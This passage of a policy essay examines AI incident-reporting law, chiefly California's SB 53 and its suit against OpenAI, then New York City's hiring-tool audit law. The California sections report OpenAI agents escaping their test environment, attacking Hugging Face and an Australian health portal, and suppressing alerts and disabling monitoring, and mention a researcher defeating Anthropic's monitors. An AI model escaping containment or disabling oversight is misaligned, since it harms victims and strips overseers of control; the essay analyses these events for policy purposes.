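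Congress has passed no comparable law. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that four senators, two from each party, announced a disclosure bill on 24 September 2026. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it. President Trump has issued an executive order against state AI regulation, but the order is likely to meet resistance, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. SB 53 remains in force. If the federal government adopts a reporting rule, California's emergency office may accept it in place of the state's rule, provided the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack.

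### When hiding an incident pays

Suppose the model company discovers an incident that SB 53 requires it to report. Let *D* be what reporting would cost the company, *p* the chance that the state finds out if it stays silent, and *F* the fine. A company that cares only about these amounts will hide the incident if

*D* > *p* × *F*.

A company might face $5 million in repairs and delays if it reports an incident, and the state might have a one-in-five chance of discovering an unreported one. With the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected penalty for not reporting is 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000, so hiding the incident saves the company $4.8 million on average. Better detection wouldn't change its decision, because even certain detection would cost only $1 million. The $10 million maximum in the earlier bill would have raised the expected penalty to $2 million, which is still less than the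 cost of reporting. At these odds, the fine would have to exceed $25 million for reporting to cost less than hiding the incident.

A $1 million fine is about 18 hours' revenue for a developer with annual revenue of exactly $500 million. European fines rise with a company's turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. With the same one-in-five chance of being fined, the maximum fine would average €60 million.

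The formula leaves out most of what a company stands to lose. If customers or journalists learn that it hid an incident, it may lose contracts, damage its reputation and face lawsuits, and it will probably have to make the repairs anyway. If *E* stands for these other losses, the company hides the incident only if

*D* > *p* × (*F* + *E*).

If other losses are $30 million, the expected cost of hiding rises to 0.2 × $31 million = $6.2 million, and reporting becomes cheaper. Only $200,000 of the $6.2 million comes from the fine. SB 53 may therefore deter companies mainly by making silence illegal, which makes exposure more embarrassing and more useful to plaintiffs.

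Lawmakers can also protect whistleblowers, which raises the chance of detection. They can keep incident reports confidential, so that a company tells only the emergency office and doesn't alarm its customers or help its competitors. Confidentiality makes honest reporting more likely, but it also keeps the report from customers, whose reaction might otherwise have been the larger penalty.

Some managers will obey a reporting law even when obeying costs more than the fine, so the formula underestimates how often they report. It also overestimates reporting by companies that don't look for incidents, since they know of none to hide or report.

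### What companies disclosed in 2026

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days. But California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Although OpenAI had lost control of its models, under the statute a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt or killed, and an attack that does less than $1 billion of damage isn't a catastrophe.

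OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. But OpenAI chose what to publish and when, and the public learned of most of the cases months after they happened.

The list was also incomplete. OpenAI later acknowledged to California investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had made only 27 of them public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The rest may have been less serious or too embarrassing to publish, and outsiders can't tell which without seeing them.

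In one published case, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age reported that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

A stricter deadline in California might not have shortened that delay. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. The report would have gone to a California office that SB 53 doesn't require to warn a foreign government. The Australian officials who ran the portal could have checked for damage and closed the gap if they had been told sooner, but the law doesn't require the developer to tell the victim.

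In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This looks more like the fourth kind of critical incident, which doesn't require an injury. The state would still have to decide whether the agents used deception and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts such reports from California's public records law. From 2027 the emergency office must publish a yearly summary, but only of combined and anonymised information.

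Another gap LaRoche identifies is that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't say what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. When outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had to rely on OpenAI's account of what had happened before it wiped an earlier message board. A developer could report an incident by the legal deadline and still have kept no evidence for investigators to examine.

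*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen a law the company had opposed. A company in its position has a good commercial reason to ask for stricter rules. While disclosure is voluntary, a developer that publishes its incidents looks more dangerous than a rival that publishes none. A rule that binds every large developer removes that disadvantage, though it may also be harder for smaller competitors to meet.

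### The case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office had opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, that are much older than SB 53, but it doesn't cite SB 53 itself.

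The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment. In its broader nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who relies on internet-connected computers, and that OpenAI should have to remove the danger.

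The Unfair Competition Law lets the state base a claim on the breach of another statute, so a violation of SB 53, which was written for frontier AI, could in principle support a case like this one. But the state had already said that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and the case rested on laws that apply to any business.

Disclosure almost certainly contributed to the suit. OpenAI's public assurances about safety gave the state something to call misleading. A company that had never described its safeguards would be harder to accuse of misdescribing them. The state also drew evidence from OpenAI's later reports. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring, as well as a research report a month later that found more capable models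 are harder to supervise.

Hugging Face told OpenAI about the attack, so the incident would probably have become public even if OpenAI had said nothing. OpenAI gave the figure of more than 80 incidents to the attorney general's office, not to the public. Duball linked the growing pressure from regulators to OpenAI's disclosures of further incidents in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It is impossible to say whether the state would have sued without OpenAI's reports, but its complaint would have contained fewer facts.

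The state used OpenAI's detailed published reports against it, which could lead other companies to conclude, wrongly, that they should disclose less. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. If the court accepts that account, the case will penalise concealment as well as unsafe testing. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singled it out for a challenge every major AI lab has identified. The court has not ruled on these claims.

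California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, return money it improperly obtained and surrender related profits. The state also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), which is trivial for OpenAI.

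Courts can count violations differently, though. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the same law and a related one. There were roughly 240,000 violations, largely because the company had distributed so many misleading documents. A claim about what OpenAI told its customers could therefore lead to much larger penalties than a claim about each escaped agent. Court orders might matter even more, because they would require OpenAI to change its testing rather than pay a fine and carry on.

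Advocacy groups have used companies' own words more aggressively. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with Public Citizen and two other groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It quotes executives' warnings about disaster and the risks Anthropic described when it registered to sell shares. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law have to show that they lost money or property. But the case still gives company lawyers another reason to prefer vague language about risk.

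### Models that only their developer uses

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI wasn't selling, so customers couldn't have compared the models' safety records or cancelled a contract over them. Even without leaving the company, an unreliable internal model that writes code or creates training data could introduce faults into the next model customers buy.

Developers of frontier models know far more about this work than anyone else does. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code asks for a description of how a company uses a model in developing others. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither specifies which facts to disclose or make public. They propose four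 groups of questions:

| Topic | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models compare with public ones; what share of computing power they use |
| Use | Which tasks they perform; how long they work without human direction; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | How the company monitors them; whether it has tried to fool its own monitors |
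| Governance | Who has access; which uses the company forbids; how it responds to worrying behaviour |

The questions about use would be especially informative. If a developer said that its agents usually worked for days without supervision, and that humans reviewed 5 per cent of their changes to the training process, a regulator would know what to investigate first. The developer could also describe the same arrangement by saying that it "maintains appropriate human oversight", but the regulator would learn almost nothing from that.

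Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several risks of disclosure. Competitors might learn about a new model or copy a method. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to do the same. Attackers, or a model trying to avoid control, could use details of the safeguards to get around them.

Charnock and colleagues propose publishing general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, sometimes after a short delay. To limit the work, developers would run the main capability tests at each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Restricting the details is sensible for most of the listed items, because a regulator can use an exact figure that a competitor shouldn't see, but the regulator needs staff who can interpret it. Charnock and colleagues concede that their proposal can't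 remove the risk to a company's reputation, which is probably one reason companies would resist it.

A researcher from METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found new weaknesses. This example supports giving outside researchers access more than it supports publication, because Anthropic could have published a description of those systems without anyone discovering the weaknesses.

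In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed federal rules requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Burden, secrecy and the missing standard

Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose complex and costly procedures whose effects reach far beyond the state. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Thierer similarly objected, in testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, that one or two large states shouldn't dictate AI policy for the whole country.

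The concern about costs is stronger for broad AI laws than for SB 53, whose heavier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Many of these companies already test their models for dangerous abilities. Perault and Ramaswamy also wrote before the late amendments, which simplified the disclosures and gave smaller developers a shorter report. The concern about conflicting rules is harder to dismiss, because a developer in three states may soon face different deadlines for reporting incidents. But the rules overlap heavily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus across jurisdictions on publishing safety frameworks, which should let a company reuse much of its work.

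Publishing a report on how agents defeated a monitoring system could help someone repeat the attack, but keeping it confidential leaves the public dependent on the state to act. SB 53's confidentiality is reasonable for technical details but less justified for the number and general nature of incidents, which OpenAI has published without an obvious disaster.

The most serious objection to SB 53 is that it requires a company to describe its safety practices without requiring the practices to be good. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that fails a certain test, while another promises to "consider the results carefully". If both release a model that failed, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. Public criticism of weak promises might lead a company to promise more, but only if critics can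 tell that the promises are weak and the company cares about the criticism.

Supporters see the lack of a standard as a temporary choice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma for lawmakers. Acting too soon may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society unprepared for serious harm. On this view, SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards while collecting evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules. Singer and colleagues add that California still has to build its ability to evaluate models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, so both now have an interest in how strictly the state applies the law.

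The argument is fairly convincing for a field that changes this fast, but it depends on the law collecting the evidence. The reporting threshold excluded the Hugging Face attack, which was the sort of event lawmakers needed to learn about. A lower threshold would have imposed no standard of conduct and been a small burden on OpenAI, which published a report on the attack anyway.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, submit to yearly outside audits and be able to shut them down quickly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. Moses adds that no California law sets a safety standard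 a frontier model must meet before release.

Newsom has since moved closer to Wiener's original position. On 18 November 2026, two days after the state sued OpenAI, his administration recommended that California set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists wider incident reporting and a power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. These measures would let the state enforce more than a company's own promises. They are still recommendations, and a bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to speed it up.

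## New York City's hiring law as a test of all five steps

California's frontier AI law has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether it changes what developers do. New York City's Local Law 144 is narrower, covering software that screens job applicants, but it has applied since July 2023, and researchers have studied every step, from the initial records to the penalties. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that New York was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law could cover the hiring product if the retailer used it to fill jobs in the city, but that would depend largely on how the retailer described its use of the scores.

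### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) gives employers that use these tools three main duties:

- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year;
- post a summary of the results on the company website;
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

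Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but the city's rules don't require the employer to offer one, although some summaries describe a right to opt out. The law also sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, so an employer can publish results that show severe bias and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

The law relies on publicity instead. Applicants would read the notices and audits and avoid employers with biased tools. Employers would then ask vendors for fairer products, and a new market in auditing would spread better testing methods. A bad result might also lead to a lawsuit or draw the attention of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. Wright and colleagues call this the law's theory of change, meaning how its rules are supposed to achieve its goal. It resembles the theory behind restaurant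 hygiene grades, although applicants have far less choice than diners.

### How the impact ratio works

Every audit has to compare how the tool treats men and women, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women. For a tool that decides who advances, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is

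0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory. This is only a rule of thumb, so an employer with a lower ratio hasn't necessarily broken the law, and one with a higher ratio can still face a claim. The rule also ignores the number of applicants. If 5 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.8, although the gap is only one person.

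An audit could easily miss the fault that the tester at the software firm found. Suppose 20 per cent of female applicants and 5 per cent of male applicants have had a career break, and the product shortlists half of the applicants without a break and a quarter of those with one. It would then shortlist 45 per cent of women and about 49 per cent of men, a ratio of 0.92. The published audit would look reassuring even though a career break halves an applicant's chances. The law doesn't require auditors to look at career breaks, pregnancy, age or disability.

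### The employer's duty and the vendor's data

The city placed these duties on employers partly because most vendors are outside its jurisdiction. The retailer would therefore have to hire an auditor for a product whose inner workings and data largely belong to the software firm.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews conducted in late 2023 with 16 people involved in the new audits. One auditor said getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles, and that the team had to be "kind of aggressive" to obtain the data. Others said that confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers kept information from them.

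Employers' records were often poor too. Some clients hadn't collected data on sex or ethnicity because they considered it sensitive, and wrongly concluded that their tools couldn't be biased. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the national population is. Auditors also said that some people in the field guess applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this.

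An auditor with good data still has a lot of freedom in choosing which rows to use. One interviewee said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees said they wouldn't do this, but a reader of the published summary couldn't tell whether an auditor had.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers to find out how much of this information reached the public. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found audit reports for 18 employers and notices for 13, and only 11 employers had both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had audit reports and 12 had notices.

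The students found the search slow and frustrating. Employers put the documents in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, often among privacy policies and diversity statements. Only 31 per cent of the documents that students thought might be audit reports really were. One employer published a bias audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

These numbers can't establish widespread lawbreaking, because outsiders can't see how much weight each employer gives a tool's output. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the retailer bases 40 per cent of its decision on the product's score, 30 per cent on experience and 30 per cent on education, the law applies. If it gives equal weight to the score and a recruiter's opinion, the law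 probably doesn't apply, even though the product is the same.

Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. They list seven possible explanations for a missing audit, which have different legal implications.

| Why the public sees no audit or notice | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
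| It doesn't use an automated tool | No |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It commissioned an audit but kept the results private | Yes, if it uses a covered tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
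| It put the documents somewhere obscure | Probably, because the city requires a conspicuous place |

The compliance rate could be anywhere from under 5 per cent, if all 391 employers used covered tools, to 100 per cent, if only the 18 that published audits did. The research can't show where in this range the actual rate falls. When the researchers asked the employers directly, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

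The employers in the study had mostly hired Cornell students, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. The students who did the search also didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. But a longer search by specialists also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits of particular tools and positions. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit.

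Some audits had also disappeared. Employers often replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, and the city kept no public collection. Gerchick and colleagues had to exclude one report because its publisher took it down before they had saved a proper copy. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that still uses a covered tool needs a new audit every year.

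### Why employers might hide a bad result

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.8. The tools in those reports may have been that fair, but auditors in the companion interviews thought many, and perhaps most, tools on the market would fail the 0.8 guideline. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

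A lawyer could have good reason to advise an employer not to publish its ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. If it publishes nothing, the city can fine it up to $1,500 for each day it uses the tool, or at most $547,500 a year by Wright and colleagues' calculation. The total could be larger if the city counted each applicant who didn't get a notice as a separate violation. But the expected fine is close to zero if the city is unlikely to notice.

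The theory of voluntary disclosure suggests that readers should distrust an employer that stays silent. Under New York City's law, they can't tell whether a silent employer is hiding a bad audit or has no hiring tool to audit, so silence does the employer little harm. The published results may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection contained more bad results, with at least one group's ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding, because an audit can contain more than twenty ratios and is counted here if only one of them is low. The low ratios all came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not from comparing all men with all women.

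### What the published figures leave out

In 83 per cent of the 116 audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The city requires auditors to publish the number of such applicants but lets them leave these people out of the impact ratio.

The employer that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would still publish a ratio of 0.8 if its tool had also rejected 20 people whose sex it never recorded. If all 20 were women, the tool selected 40 of 120 women, and the real ratio is 0.33 / 0.50 ≈ 0.67, well below the guideline. If all 20 were men, the tool selected 50 of 120 men, and the real ratio is 0.96.

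An outsider usually doesn't know how many of the unrecorded applicants advanced. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated a range for each group. If *a* people in a group applied, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* other applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

The lower figure applies if all the unrecorded applicants belonged to this group and the tool rejected them, and the upper figure applies if it selected them all. In the example, the selection rate for women could be from 33 to 50 per cent, and their impact ratio from 0.67 to 1.

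Across the audits that gave enough information, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the missing applicants came from one group. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The true ratios could also be higher than the published ones, so neither percentage is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

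Missing data matters most for small groups. In an example in the city's rules, a tool selects 18 of 41 Native American applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.85. Another 250 applicants have no recorded race or sex. If 25 of them were Native Americans whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall to 0.53. An auditor could also omit this group's ratio because the group makes up less than 2 per cent of the applicants.

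Pooling employers' data can hide a disparity at one of them even when the records are complete. The city lets employers that use the same tool share an audit of their combined data if each contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the retailer's tool selects 50 of 100 men but only 25 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.5. A larger company using the same tool selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. Together they select 500 of 1,000 men and 475 of 1,000 women, and both can publish a ratio of 0.95.

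Readers often can't tell how much of a report's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues noticed identical results in reports posted by different companies, which they called "silent duplicates". Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by the vendor HireVue probably drew on the same analyses. Sharing analyses may have been legal, but an applicant to JetBlue learns little from the report about how JetBlue uses the tool.

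When an employer doesn't have enough real data, its auditor may use test data, as happened in about 16 per cent of the reports. In some of these audits, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores are roughly equal for every group, whatever the real tool does. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Tools that score applicants raise a further problem, because the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, and an employer may use a different cut-off. Suppose 48 of 100 women and 52 of 100 men score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the retailer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, even though the audit's figure of 0.92 is accurate.

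### What applicants could learn

An applicant who found one of these reports would struggle to use it. None of the 13 distinct reports in Wright and colleagues' study explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Auditors don't have to explain that a lower impact ratio means a larger disparity. Applicants also can't compare the hiring tool with the employer's human recruiters, because no law requires the employer to publish how biased those recruiters are.

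Specialists had trouble too. In 62 per cent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the jobs for which employers used the tool. Under the city's definition, the most selected group has an impact ratio of exactly 1 and no group can score higher, but 54 per cent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. These auditors had apparently chosen a different group for comparison.

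Some companies nonetheless made sweeping claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although its public report didn't give the number of applicants in each group. An auditor said that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Applicants who trusted these statements would be worse informed than if they had never seen the audits.

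The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about their role. Some thought an independent auditor should only give a verdict, while others also advised clients on how to reduce bias. Many audited companies they already had a relationship with. The city bars auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but it doesn't license them or routinely check their work, and clients can choose their own auditors. Some employers had treated another of their own departments as an independent auditor, which the final rules don't allow.

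### One violation or seventeen

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. Applicants who don't know that a tool rejected them have little reason to complain, and those who do know can't tell whether the law covers the tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The review called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,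 NYC Promises Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving, for example, audit quality, auditors' independence and how companies posted the results. Nobody had fully investigated these, so the real number may be lower. But the gap suggests that the department lacked a reliable way to read the documents. It hadn't used its own formal procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

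All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The department therefore checked the employers that had done the most to comply and left out those that had published no audits.

The city replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified relying mainly on complaints. The first claim is weak because null compliance makes such evidence very hard to get, and the city won't get it from a helpline that misdirects callers. The city agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better staff training, more technical help and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller's staff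 had identified.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and produced the silent duplicates, so they have an interest in employers taking the law seriously. DLA Piper, which advises employers, reports the same main figures.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that the department can do so. The law's text favours the Comptroller's view, since it lets the city go to court to correct violations and doesn't require a complaint first.

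The department has since become more assertive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. In autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI regulation strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. But as of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144.

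A published audit could still lead to a penalty under discrimination law, because rejected applicants can sue and the city's human rights commission can act. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a bad result could support such a case, but another thought most applicants would find the burden of proof impossible to meet. In April 2025, after the hiring law took effect, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes rather than intentional discrimination. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 is therefore less likely to face federal action than the city's lawmakers probably expected, though private lawsuits remain possible.

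### The case for a first attempt

Most of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the law's intentions but didn't think it worked very well. One compared it to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but has to come before the better ones.

The auditors described some benefits that never appear on a website. One said the audits gave clients a single document about their AI system and a shared vocabulary for discussing it. The same auditor compared clients' reactions to the stages of grief, saying that clients first insisted they must have sent the wrong data, then despaired, and eventually accepted the result. Another auditor had clients who were reluctant to share data but gave full access after early results showed a problem.

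Wright and colleagues likewise think the law is most likely to help by making employers stop, measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. This would be an effect of internal transparency, since it can happen even if no applicant reads the audit. But the evidence is thin, because the auditors who praise this process also sell it, and nobody has measured whether their clients' tools became fairer.

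Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers stopped using AI hiring tools even without enforcement, and one employer told Wright and colleagues the same. A disclosure duty can therefore change behaviour when the threat of a penalty is weak. Hiring may not have become fairer, though, because a recruiter who replaces a biased tool may be just as biased.

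The law also made its own weaknesses easier to study, because researchers needed the published audits to discover the random scores and to calculate how much the missing data might matter. These findings are useful to lawmakers elsewhere, though they do little for people who applied for jobs in the meantime.

### Repairs for each step

Researchers have proposed many changes, which address different steps between a tool's first test and a penalty.

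| Step | Proposed repairs | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Give vendors duties as well as employers; cover more groups, such as older and disabled applicants | Groves and colleagues; Gerchick and colleagues |
| Reaches a forum | Cover any tool that gives applicants a simple score or ranking; collect all audits in one public place and keep the old ones | Wright and colleagues; Gerchick and colleagues |
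| Understood | Use a standard format; set rules for an auditor's overall verdict; publish information about the alternative to the tool | Gerchick and colleagues; Wright and colleagues |
| Checked | Give auditors more access; publish results for applicants of unknown race or sex; set standards for auditors | Gerchick and colleagues; Groves and colleagues |
| Followed by a consequence | Set a minimum impact ratio; make employers register an audit before using a tool; fine those that don't | Wright and colleagues; Gerchick and colleagues |

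The change to the law's scope is probably the most urgent, because several of the others depend on it. A compulsory register won't reveal much if an employer can avoid it by deciding that its tool carries only half the weight in a decision. If the law covered every tool that scores or ranks applicants, the city could ask vendors or employers which tools they use and look for missing audits. More small employers would have to pay for audits, but could share some of the cost if vendors had to supply the basic tests.

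A minimum impact ratio would give a bad result a direct consequence, though Wright and colleagues accept that any minimum would be somewhat arbitrary. It would also give employers more reason to report flattering data. In the earlier example, an employer that left out 20 rejected women could report 0.8 and pass, while one that kept complete records would report 0.67 and fail. The city would therefore need to improve its checks before it introduced a minimum.

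Wright and colleagues note that employers have no protection from lawsuits over problems their audits disclose. Such protection might encourage employers to publish honest audits, much as it might encourage them to keep candid internal records. But it would have to preserve the claims of applicants the tool had already rejected, so employers would still have some reason not to disclose problems.

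New York City can't easily impose duties on a vendor in another state, so some of these fixes would need a state or federal law. One auditor suggested that vendors should publish the audits of every employer that uses their tools. Readers could then compare the retailer's results with other employers' instead of seeing a single pooled figure. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that all their recommendations together would be enough, because an audit of one tool can't show what happens when recruiters and other software act on its scores.
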